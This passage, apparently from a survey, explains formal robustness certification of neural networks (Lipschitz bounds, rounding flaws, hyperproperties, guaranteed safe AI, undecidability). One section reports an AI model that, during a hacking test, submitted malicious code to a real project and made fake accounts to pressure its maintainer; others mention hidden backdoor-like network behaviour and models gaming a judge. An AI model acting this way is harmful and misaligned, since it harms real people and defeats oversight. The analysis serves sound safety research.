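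These two limits are close together. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.99 after one prompt and "no" has a probability of 0.99 after another. The lead of "yes" over "no" must then fall from 4.6 to −4.6. If the prompts differ only in two tokens that are 0.5 apart, this drop of 9.2 requires a slope of at least 18. A bound of 120 or more on the slope excludes nothing, because it allows the lead to change by 60 over that distance, which is its full range from −30 to 30.

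Most CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from any image of another class, so for an image classifier the same reversal needs a slope of only 2. Representable images can be as close as 1/255, so a bound on the lead becomes vacuous only at about 15,300. A global bound for an image classifier can therefore be thousands of times larger than the task requires and still exclude something, whereas the bound for a language model in this example has to be within seven times what the task requires.

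## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

A Lipschitz certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the network and the program that certifies it both compute with rounded ones. In the common 32-bit format, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Adding a million to 0.34 and then subtracting a million gives 0.3125, because the representable numbers near a million are 1/16 apart.

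A certifier is sound if everything it certifies about a model is true. Soundness can fail because the code contains a mistake, because the program's value for L is below the true Lipschitz constant, or because rounding affects the certifier's calculation or the network's own output.

### Estimating L from below

The product bound needs the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix W. Programs usually estimate it with power iteration. They start with a random vector v and repeatedly replace it with WᵀWv, rescaled. Each round turns v towards the direction that W lengthens most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which W lengthens the current v. W lengthens no vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate can't be too high, but it is too low until v points exactly in the direction that W lengthens most.

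The Lipschitz constant L is in the denominator of the certified radius, so underestimating L inflates every radius. If the program's L is half the true constant, its radii may be twice the correct size. Errors multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 10 percent too low, their product is 35 percent of the correct value, and the radii are 2.9 times as large as they should be.

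*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) bounds the same number, the largest singular value of W, from above. The method starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never less than the largest one. Replacing W with WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest one larger relative to the others. The square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is then a tighter upper bound on the largest singular value of W, and further rounds tighten it again.

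Take a matrix that triples horizontal lengths and leaves vertical ones unchanged. Its largest singular value is 3. If power iteration starts from a diagonal vector, the two methods give these values:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Gram iteration gives a valid upper bound no matter when it is stopped. In tests by Delattre and colleagues, it converged to the limits of the computer's precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each round of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices.

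Leino and colleagues used power iteration for their globally robust networks. They noted that the shortened version they ran during training might not give an upper bound, which does no harm if a true upper bound is computed afterwards. For testing, they ran the method to convergence, which makes the error very small in most cases but still doesn't prove that the result is an upper bound.

### Mistakes in a published certifier

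*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports two coding mistakes and a rounding problem in the program that Leino's group released. One mistake made the computed Lipschitz constant far too small for some networks with very small weights. The other made the program certify, at any radius, inputs for which the network gives every class the same score, even though these inputs lie on a boundary between classes. Rounding could also turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into zero, which makes every certified radius infinite.

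To demonstrate the danger, they trained an ordinary network on MNIST digits without trying to make it robust. They then altered its weights while leaving its true Lipschitz constant practically unchanged. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42 percent at a radius of 1.58. But of the 10,000 test images, attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 that the program had certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2 percent.

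A dishonest developer could use such a flaw to make a model look robust to anyone who checks it with the standard program. Ordinary attacks easily expose an error this large, because they give an upper bound far below the certified lower bound. An error smaller than the usual gap between the two bounds could go unnoticed.

The flaws probably had little effect on the results Leino's group published. On three networks trained with the group's method, the old program certified a robust accuracy at most 0.22 percentage points higher than a sound replacement did.

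Tobler and colleagues wrote the replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that proves whether code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, then every input that produces those scores keeps its class under any change of up to ε. The proof covers the calculation of the bounds and the final comparison, but assumes some standard facts about matrices. The program uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. After each round, it shortens the numbers to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error.

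Computing the bounds with exact fractions is slow. It took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one, although certifying each answer afterwards took only about 8 milliseconds. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that layers usually add to their results. Such networks perform poorly on photographs: the CIFAR-10 network had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95 percent at the conventional radius, compared with 78.1 percent for the best networks at the time, which this program can't handle.

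### Rounding in the certifier

Rounding can make a certificate false even when the code has no mistakes. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022) looked for adversarial examples just inside the radius that a certifier had computed. Some of their targets were linear classifiers. The formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for these classifiers, so even a tiny overestimate puts part of the certified region on the other side. They moved each input towards the boundary by almost the whole radius, then tried many neighbouring representable values.

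On MNIST, the attack worked for up to 23 percent of inputs to a linear classifier and up to 15 percent of inputs to a neural network. These figures were calculated using ordinary software to measure the length of the change, which introduces its own rounding errors. The attack still worked, though less often, when a guaranteed upper limit on that length was used instead.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably fix this, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. Jin and colleagues found cases where even subtracting 0.1 was not enough. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and always rounds them outwards. The true radius then lies between two known limits, and the program certifies the lower one. Computing with exact fractions also solves the problem.

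### Rounding in the network

Neither remedy helps if the network itself rounds. Lipschitz certificates usually understate a network's robustness, but the margin this leaves is not always enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026) showed this for the verified certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For each of three networks, a search found 30 certified inputs for which the 32-bit network gave a different class within the certified distance. These distances were at most about two millionths, and Murray found no false certificates when searching around ordinary test images at the usual radii.

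Murray then altered the weights so that one layer adds a large constant to its results and the next subtracts its effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic it causes large rounding errors, as in the example with the million. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search now refuted 24 certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 percent of those issued). A developer who has trained a network like these in the normal way can therefore rely on a real-arithmetic certificate in practice, but an auditor who receives the weights from somebody else can't.

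Raising L would not solve this. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it runs has no useful Lipschitz bound. Murray keeps the bound for real arithmetic and adds two error terms. The new check certifies an input x at radius ε if

margin − √2 · L · ε − E_x − E_ball > 0

The margin here is the one that the rounded network computes at x, which may exceed the real-arithmetic margin by up to E_x. Moving to another input within ε lowers the real-arithmetic margin by at most √2 · L · ε. Rounding at that second input may lower the computed margin by up to E_ball, a limit that holds for every input in the ball. (In place of √2 · L, Murray uses a separate bound for each pair of classes, which is at least as tight.)

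The method finds the error terms by tracking rounding errors through the network. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most roughly its Lipschitz bound, then adds new error. The new error is roughly proportional to n · u times the size of the numbers, where n is the number of products in each sum and u is the largest relative error of a single operation. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

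The table gives the certified robust accuracy in percent. EMNIST-Balanced is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

| Images | Radius | 64-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit with measurements | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 0 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 0 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 0 |

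At 64 bits, the results are the same as in exact arithmetic. The "with measurements" column is for a version that also runs the network at 64 bits before deployment and uses measurements from that run in place of some worst-case estimates.

The drop is largest for CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the radius is small. An average CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 29, roughly 207 times the radius. Murray trained a network with the same hidden layers on a different set of handwritten characters, for which that ratio was only 35, and the drop was less than one percentage point.

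Other kinds of verifier can lose far more of their certified images when rounding is included. DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron separately, certified 41.26 percent of the CIFAR-10 images in exact arithmetic, over a somewhat smaller region around each image. With 32-bit rounding included, this fell to 3.00 percent. DeepPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the network.

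At 16 bits, Murray's check certifies nothing because n · u is no longer small: u is 1/2,048, compared with about 1 in 17 million at 32 bits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each sum in the first layer has 784 terms, and its rounding error can reach (1 + u)^784 − 1, or 47 percent of the terms' combined size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the error can reach 348 percent. Later layers can amplify it further.

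The worst case assumes that nearly all the rounding errors push in the same direction, so this result doesn't show that 16-bit networks are fragile. The false certificates Murray found at 16 bits had radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009, well below the usual radii.

Murray used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler's code is verified, but its specification assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

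### The same weights on different machines

The order in which a program adds numbers affects the rounding, and that order can depend on the processor, the software and the number of images processed at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on such details. One network classified 98.11 percent of MNIST digits correctly in some settings and 0.11 percent in others, with the same weights. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. Running a verifier at higher precision doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still computes a different function from the one in the proof.

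None of those verifiers used Lipschitz bounds, but the objection applies to any proof that assumes the network computes in real arithmetic. Murray's error terms cover every order of addition, provided that each operation follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, breaks these rules by replacing extremely small 32-bit results with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case with larger error terms, but leaves code written for particular hardware to future work.

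### Large models at low precision

Large models usually run at 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. Murray's certifier rejects any network for which n · u is 1 or more. If a layer adds up 4,096 products, a typical number for a language model, n · u is 2 in the 16-bit format float16. It is 16 in bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, because bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits.

At 32 bits, the size of the network also affects how many certified inputs are lost. On a set of physics data, widening a network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons increased the loss from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. With measurements at 64 bits, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

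These figures for 16 bits are somewhat pessimistic, because many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products at 32 bits. Murray leaves this case to future work. Adding at 32 bits would reduce n · u for the additions to about 0.0002, but rounding each result back to 16 bits could still substantially increase the margin needed at small radii. In a 1-Lipschitz network with ten layers, given a CIFAR-10 image of length 29, each rounding can move the layer's output by 29/2,048, or 0.014, which adds up to 0.14 over ten layers. The gap between two scores can then be wrong by 0.2 at each of the two inputs that the check compares. Certifying a radius of 0.141 would therefore require a margin of about 0.6 instead of 0.2.

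Low precision can also affect L itself. LipNeXt uses reduced precision in training, and Brau and colleagues point out that its bound of 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. If rounding raised each layer's constant to 1.001, the product over 128 layers could reach 1.14, and radii computed with L = 1 could be 14 percent too large. Computing an upper bound on L from the stored weights after training would correct this.

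For language models, rounding is a secondary problem, because the proven bounds are vacuous even in exact real arithmetic. The layer bounds that make L so large would also multiply the rounding errors, so the error terms would be huge even at 32-bit precision. Tighter layer bounds would reduce both L and the error terms.

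## Whether a global property could certify a general system

A general AI system, such as a language model that writes software, answers medical questions and manages a company's email, has no fixed list of tasks for testers to work through. A global property is appealing for such a system because it holds for every input, including those from uses nobody has thought of yet. To count as evidence of safety, the property must be one that people can state precisely and check for the system they want to use. It must also be non-vacuous and imply that the harm in question can't happen.

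A property can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. "The system never helps anyone to hurt people" would exclude a great deal of harm, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula. "No reply is longer than 4,000 characters" is precise, easy to check and not vacuous, but it would still allow instructions for making a poison, which can be shorter than that.

A Lipschitz bound is precise once someone has chosen the norms, and it is easy to check for a network designed with it in mind. For image networks it can be informative even at two billion parameters, but the bounds proved for language models of useful quality are vacuous. It rules out abrupt changes in output between nearby inputs, and most of the harms people fear from a general system don't take that form. For example, a model can be very stable and still give the same dangerous instructions to everyone who asks, however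 they word the request.

### Properties of several runs

Other global properties might do better. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) puts monotonicity, fairness and global robustness into the same mathematical form as Lipschitz bounds. All four are hyperproperties, which relate several runs of one system. An ordinary property, such as "the risk score never exceeds 0.5", concerns one run at a time, so a single input with a score of 0.6 refutes it. Refuting a Lipschitz bound takes two runs whose outputs differ too much for the distance between their inputs.

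Many verifiers can check only ordinary properties. Boetius and Leue get around this by joining two copies of the network to two small hand-built networks, a generator and a checker. Suppose the property is that no small shift in the input changes the scores by more than a permitted amount. The generator takes an input and a shift, and passes the original input to one copy and the shifted one to the other. The checker subtracts the largest difference between the two outputs from the permitted amount. The verifier then only has to show that the result is never negative, which is an ordinary property of the combined network.

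Monotonicity means that as a chosen input feature rises, the output never falls, or alternatively never rises. For example, a car's estimate of its stopping distance should not fall as its speed rises. Even this simple property is easy to state wrongly. Boetius and Leue's formula applies to any two inputs where the second has an equal or larger value for the chosen feature, even if their other features differ. Two inputs with equal values for that feature can therefore be compared in either order, so their outputs must be equal. Taken literally, the formula requires the estimated stopping distance to depend only on speed and ignore ice on the road. Holding the other features fixed corrects the mistake, but a verifier given the original formula would check the wrong property without warning.

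A fairness property requires a classifier to put two people in the same class if they differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but are nearly the same in everything else. As with global robustness, a strict version fails for people close to the boundary between classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the rule only if the network gives at least one person's predicted class a probability above a threshold κ.

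A network can satisfy the property vacuously if the confidence threshold κ is too high. If a two-class network's scores never differ by more than 2, its confidence never exceeds 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With κ = 0.9, the property never applies, so the network passes regardless of how it treats people. Athavale and colleagues can search for the lowest κ at which a network passes, but that value is useful only if we also know how often the network's confidence exceeds it.

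Like a Lipschitz bound, all these properties hold for a system that gives the same output every time. For example, a model that approves every request for help with a poisoning is monotone, fair and globally robust. So none of these properties can rule out a harm that a system could do by always behaving the same way.

Some harms consist in a difference between two runs of a system, and a hyperproperty, which compares runs, can be the right thing to prove for them. Discrimination and leaking secrets are both examples, although a proof of fairness treats a postcode as a legitimate reason for a decision even where it reveals a person's ethnicity. If changing a password never changes anything an outsider can see, the outsider can't learn anything about the password from the system's output. Security engineers prove properties like this for ordinary software. A similar proof for an AI assistant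 would rule out leaking the password through its output, without anyone having to define what a harmful message looks like. But the assistant would need a separate channel for using the password, because logging in depends on it.

### The size of verified networks

Checking hyperproperties of an already trained network is possible only for small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, describes SABRE, a tool for checking global robustness. SABRE bounds the difference between each neuron's values in two runs of the network, layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, it picks a neuron and handles positive and negative differences separately, which gives tighter bounds in each case. It repeats this until it has settled every case or reaches its time limit, which ranges from seven minutes to two hours.

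| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 47 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 21 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 36 |

The percentages include problems that a simpler method solved before SABRE had to split any cases.

For images, each "global" problem covers only pairs of images inside a small box around one seed image. In the largest CIFAR-10 boxes, every colour value may differ from the seed by up to 12/256. Such a box is about one part in 10^3158 of the space of all CIFAR-10 images.

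The problem gets much harder as more of the image is allowed to vary. Two copies of the smaller digit network contain 2,068 ReLUs. When an eighth of the pixels could change, the tool's bounds left an average of 17 ReLUs undecided, meaning that each might or might not replace its input with zero. When all the pixels could change, the average was 406. Trying every combination would take about 130,000 cases for 17 undecided ReLUs and about 10^122 for 406. SABRE needs far fewer cases, but on a set of 45 problems it solved 41 when an eighth of the pixels could change and 24 when all of them could.

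The image networks of Hu and colleagues are far larger, and their Lipschitz bound of 1 covers every pair of inputs. Each layer is designed to preserve or shrink distances, so no search was necessary. A global proof about a large network is therefore possible, but so far only for a property the designers chose before training.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

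Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

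The failure was too little sensitivity to an important fact, the harm to real people. It resembles the excessive invariance of some image classifiers, and a low Lipschitz constant would not reveal the failure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof that excluded such an attack would have to refer to the maintainer and to what the code does once somebody installs it. The best-known proposal for proofs of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of its 17 authors is Christian Szegedy, whose group had named adversarial examples a decade earlier. The proposal has three components:

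- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, while people care about outcomes. The barrier certificates used for robots already have all three components on a small scale.

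"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data, to level 5. A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 5 uses no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A Lipschitz bound belongs at level 5, but only because it refers to nothing outside the network.

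People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. This could work for a household robot. If the model includes a maximum speed at which people can move, the robot can keep far enough away to stop in time, whatever a person decides to do. The approach works much less well for a chatbot, because hardly any useful answer is provably safe if the model allows readers to do anything they like with it.

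A world model can also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most one in a million at each step, a guarantee covering 10,000 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 0.999999^10,000, or about 99 percent. If the chance is at most one in ten thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent. Somebody also has to justify the error rate, which is hardest for situations that have never occurred.

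Critics doubted that this could work for the most important threats. They argued that proofs are about symbols, which only approximate the physical world. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require simulating a human body over years, starting from measurements that nobody can take. They expected AI to speed up proving, but to speed up modelling too late to help. They also asked how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine on their desk or the chatbot they use over the internet.

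The virus example is somewhat unfair to the proposal, which includes much narrower goals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking each order against a list of forbidden sequences doesn't require a simulated body. But the list can contain only known dangers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds. The work is harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The AI system hasn't changed, but a proof based on the old world model no longer shows that its help is safe.

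Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This doesn't follow for the kind of model a proof needs. A burglar only needs to find one unlocked window, and can try another if the first is locked, but a proof that the house is secure has to cover every window.

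They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the models accurate enough for a guarantee.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, verifying even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised work, but that has changed. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the proof.

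The same has happened with ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 chosen entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

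The effort of proving is therefore a much weaker objection than it was, but the specification can still be wrong. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files released by OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A proof checker can't catch this, because it checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to defining the specification correctly. He argued that it doesn't matter if an AI system hallucinates while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid attempt.

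The specification for the Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century, so an expert can check that the file states it correctly without reading the millions of lines that follow. The specification for the software libraries is also simple, because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every program, although a library that returns wrong answers without crashing still meets it. Nobody has a comparably short and agreed statement of what a general AI system must not do.

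The world model is harder still, because it has no equivalent of a proof checker. A program can reject a faulty proof within minutes, but only observation can show that a model of a virus or an electricity market is wrong, and the observation may come too late. AI can help write such models and look for mistakes in them. The recent successes are weak evidence that this will work, because mathematics needs no model of the physical world and the software proofs needed only a model of a computer, which people designed to follow exact rules.

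Cryptography can partly establish which system a proof describes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on zkSNARKs, a type of cryptographic proof. A company would commit to one model in advance and attach a proof to each response, so that users could check that this model had produced it. If somebody had also proved that model safe, users would know that the safety proof applied to the answers they received. This wouldn't help with a DNA synthesiser, whose owner would still have to check that the hardware matches its description.

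### Arbitrary programs and fixed networks

Some researchers argue that certifying a general system is mathematically impossible. They usually start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI. They assume that a program called the judge can tell whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. They then prove that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all the model's outputs.

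Suppose a verifier V could always determine correctly whether a model would ever produce an unacceptable output. Somebody could then write a model that contains a copy of V and runs it on the model's own code. The model produces an unacceptable output if V approves it, and only acceptable outputs if V rejects it. V is wrong in both cases, so no such V can exist.

This argument requires V to return "yes" or "no" for every model. A verifier that may also return "unknown" avoids the contradiction, because it can return "unknown" for the model built to defeat it. Such a verifier can still be sound, and Lipschitz certifiers already work this way. Rice's theorem therefore allows a verifier that approves some useful systems and no unsafe ones, but not one that also approves every safe system.

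The software libraries illustrate the difference. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will crash. Claude nevertheless proved that these programs don't crash on the stated inputs. It can't have tried every input, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 inputs of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs were possible because people had written the programs in a way that gives reasons why they work.

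Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single network with inputs of limited size, because one could in principle run the network on every input. Melo and colleagues note that questions about such a network are decidable but intractable. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so there are about 10^7398 images to try.

Cleverer methods avoid most of this work in many cases, but the complexity results Großmann summarises suggest that they can't always do so. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violating input is easy to check once found, but no known method can always find one, or prove that none exists, in a manageable time. For a kind of transformer whose attention picks out a single position, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

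These results also limit what AI provers can do. Most computer scientists believe that the problem classes NP and coNP are different. If they are right, some true statements of the form "no input violates this property" have no short proof for ReLU networks, so no AI system could find one. Training does not particularly favor networks whose properties have short proofs, whereas a programmer who wants colleagues to understand the code has a reason to write it in a way that keeps such proofs short.

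Großmann also notes that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. For example, computing Lipschitz constants is NP-hard for networks in general, but a chain of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz bound of 1 that anyone can verify one layer at a time.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a more powerful kind of system, one that can run any computation, given enough memory, and can rewrite its own code without limit.

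For systems that don't change, the paper adds Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite computers doesn't help, because no general method can certify a system for all possible finite computers at once, but accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed finite structure, though it can be intractable. That concession matters in practice because a developer needs a guarantee only for the computers on which the system will run.

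The paper's main new result is that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system certified safe today will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the rule the system uses to produce its successor. According to the paper, having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would be just as hard to verify.

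The theorem covers arbitrary rules for self-modification, but a designer can choose the rule. Suppose the system may install a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe and keeps the same restriction. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe by induction. The system will sometimes have to give up a good improvement because it lacks a proof. The argument fails if the system can tamper with the checker. It also fails if the specification is wrong, because every later version inherits the mistake.

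Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, which works on this principle, but regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality. The paper concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and it calls such a system narrow. That is partly a matter of definition, since a model with fixed weights that could do every office job in a hospital would count as narrow. The theorems rule out certifying a system that is free to become anything, but leave open whether useful systems need that freedom.

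### Systems built to be provable

Melo and colleagues similarly conclude from their own theorem that developers should build AI systems so that the proof follows from the design. Developers would start with components that have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, as the designers of 1-Lipschitz networks do.

Many properties of individual agents don't carry over so easily to a group of agents. Suppose two agents follow the rule "never delete the only copy of a file". Two copies exist, each agent sees that there is another, and each deletes a different copy at the same moment. Each followed the rule according to what it saw, but the file is gone. Großmann makes the same point about society, where AI systems that each behave well may still produce bad results together.

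Melo and colleagues also describe a construction that works for any model that always halts. The judge checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept, so every output the system returns is acceptable to the judge. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the model's size or on understanding how the model works. The abstaining classifier built by Leino and colleagues follows the same pattern, with a certified radius as the test and ⊥ as the default.

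The condition that the model always finishes matters for agents because they run in a loop and may never reach a final output. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. A judge that checks only the final output would be too late to stop an agent from sending emails or deleting files along the way, so the judge has to check each action before the agent takes it.

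Not every system has a safe default like a chatbot's option to decline to answer. A car on a motorway can't simply stop responding. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which relies on weaker assumptions and has a smaller specification, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. They also note that it can be easier to specify safety for the whole car than for its parts. Nobody can formally define what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anything" can be defined in terms of positions and speeds.

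The value of the guarantee then depends on the judge. If the judge is another neural network, it can cover vague ideas such as harm, but the proof shows only that this network accepts every output. A model trained or prompted to get its outputs approved may find ones that the judge accepts but people would reject. If the judge is a short list of rules, people can read it and see what is guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only what the rules mention.

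For example, a company could let an AI agent pay invoices through a filter that allows at most $500 a day, and only to accounts on a fixed list. That limit is a global property because it holds for every input, whichever model the agent uses and however sensitive that model is. It meets all four conditions for one harm, the loss of more than $500 a day through the agent's payments, as long as the agent can't pay by another route or change the list. The agent may still pay the wrong invoices within the limit every day.
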